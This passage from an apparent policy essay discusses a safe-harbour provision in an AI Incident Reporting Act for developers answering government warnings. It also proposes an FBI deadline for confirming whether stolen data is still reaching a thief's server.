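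The AI Incident Reporting Act contains a safe harbour that would suit a developer's reply to a government warning. Nobody could use the developer's report as evidence against it in court, and governments couldn't use the report to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. Agencies could still use the report to prevent harm.

The FBI should have a deadline as well. If the developer replies within 24 hours that it has found nothing, the FBI should tell it within another day whether data is still reaching the thief's server. Otherwise, the developer would have to guess whether to keep searching or reconnect its systems.
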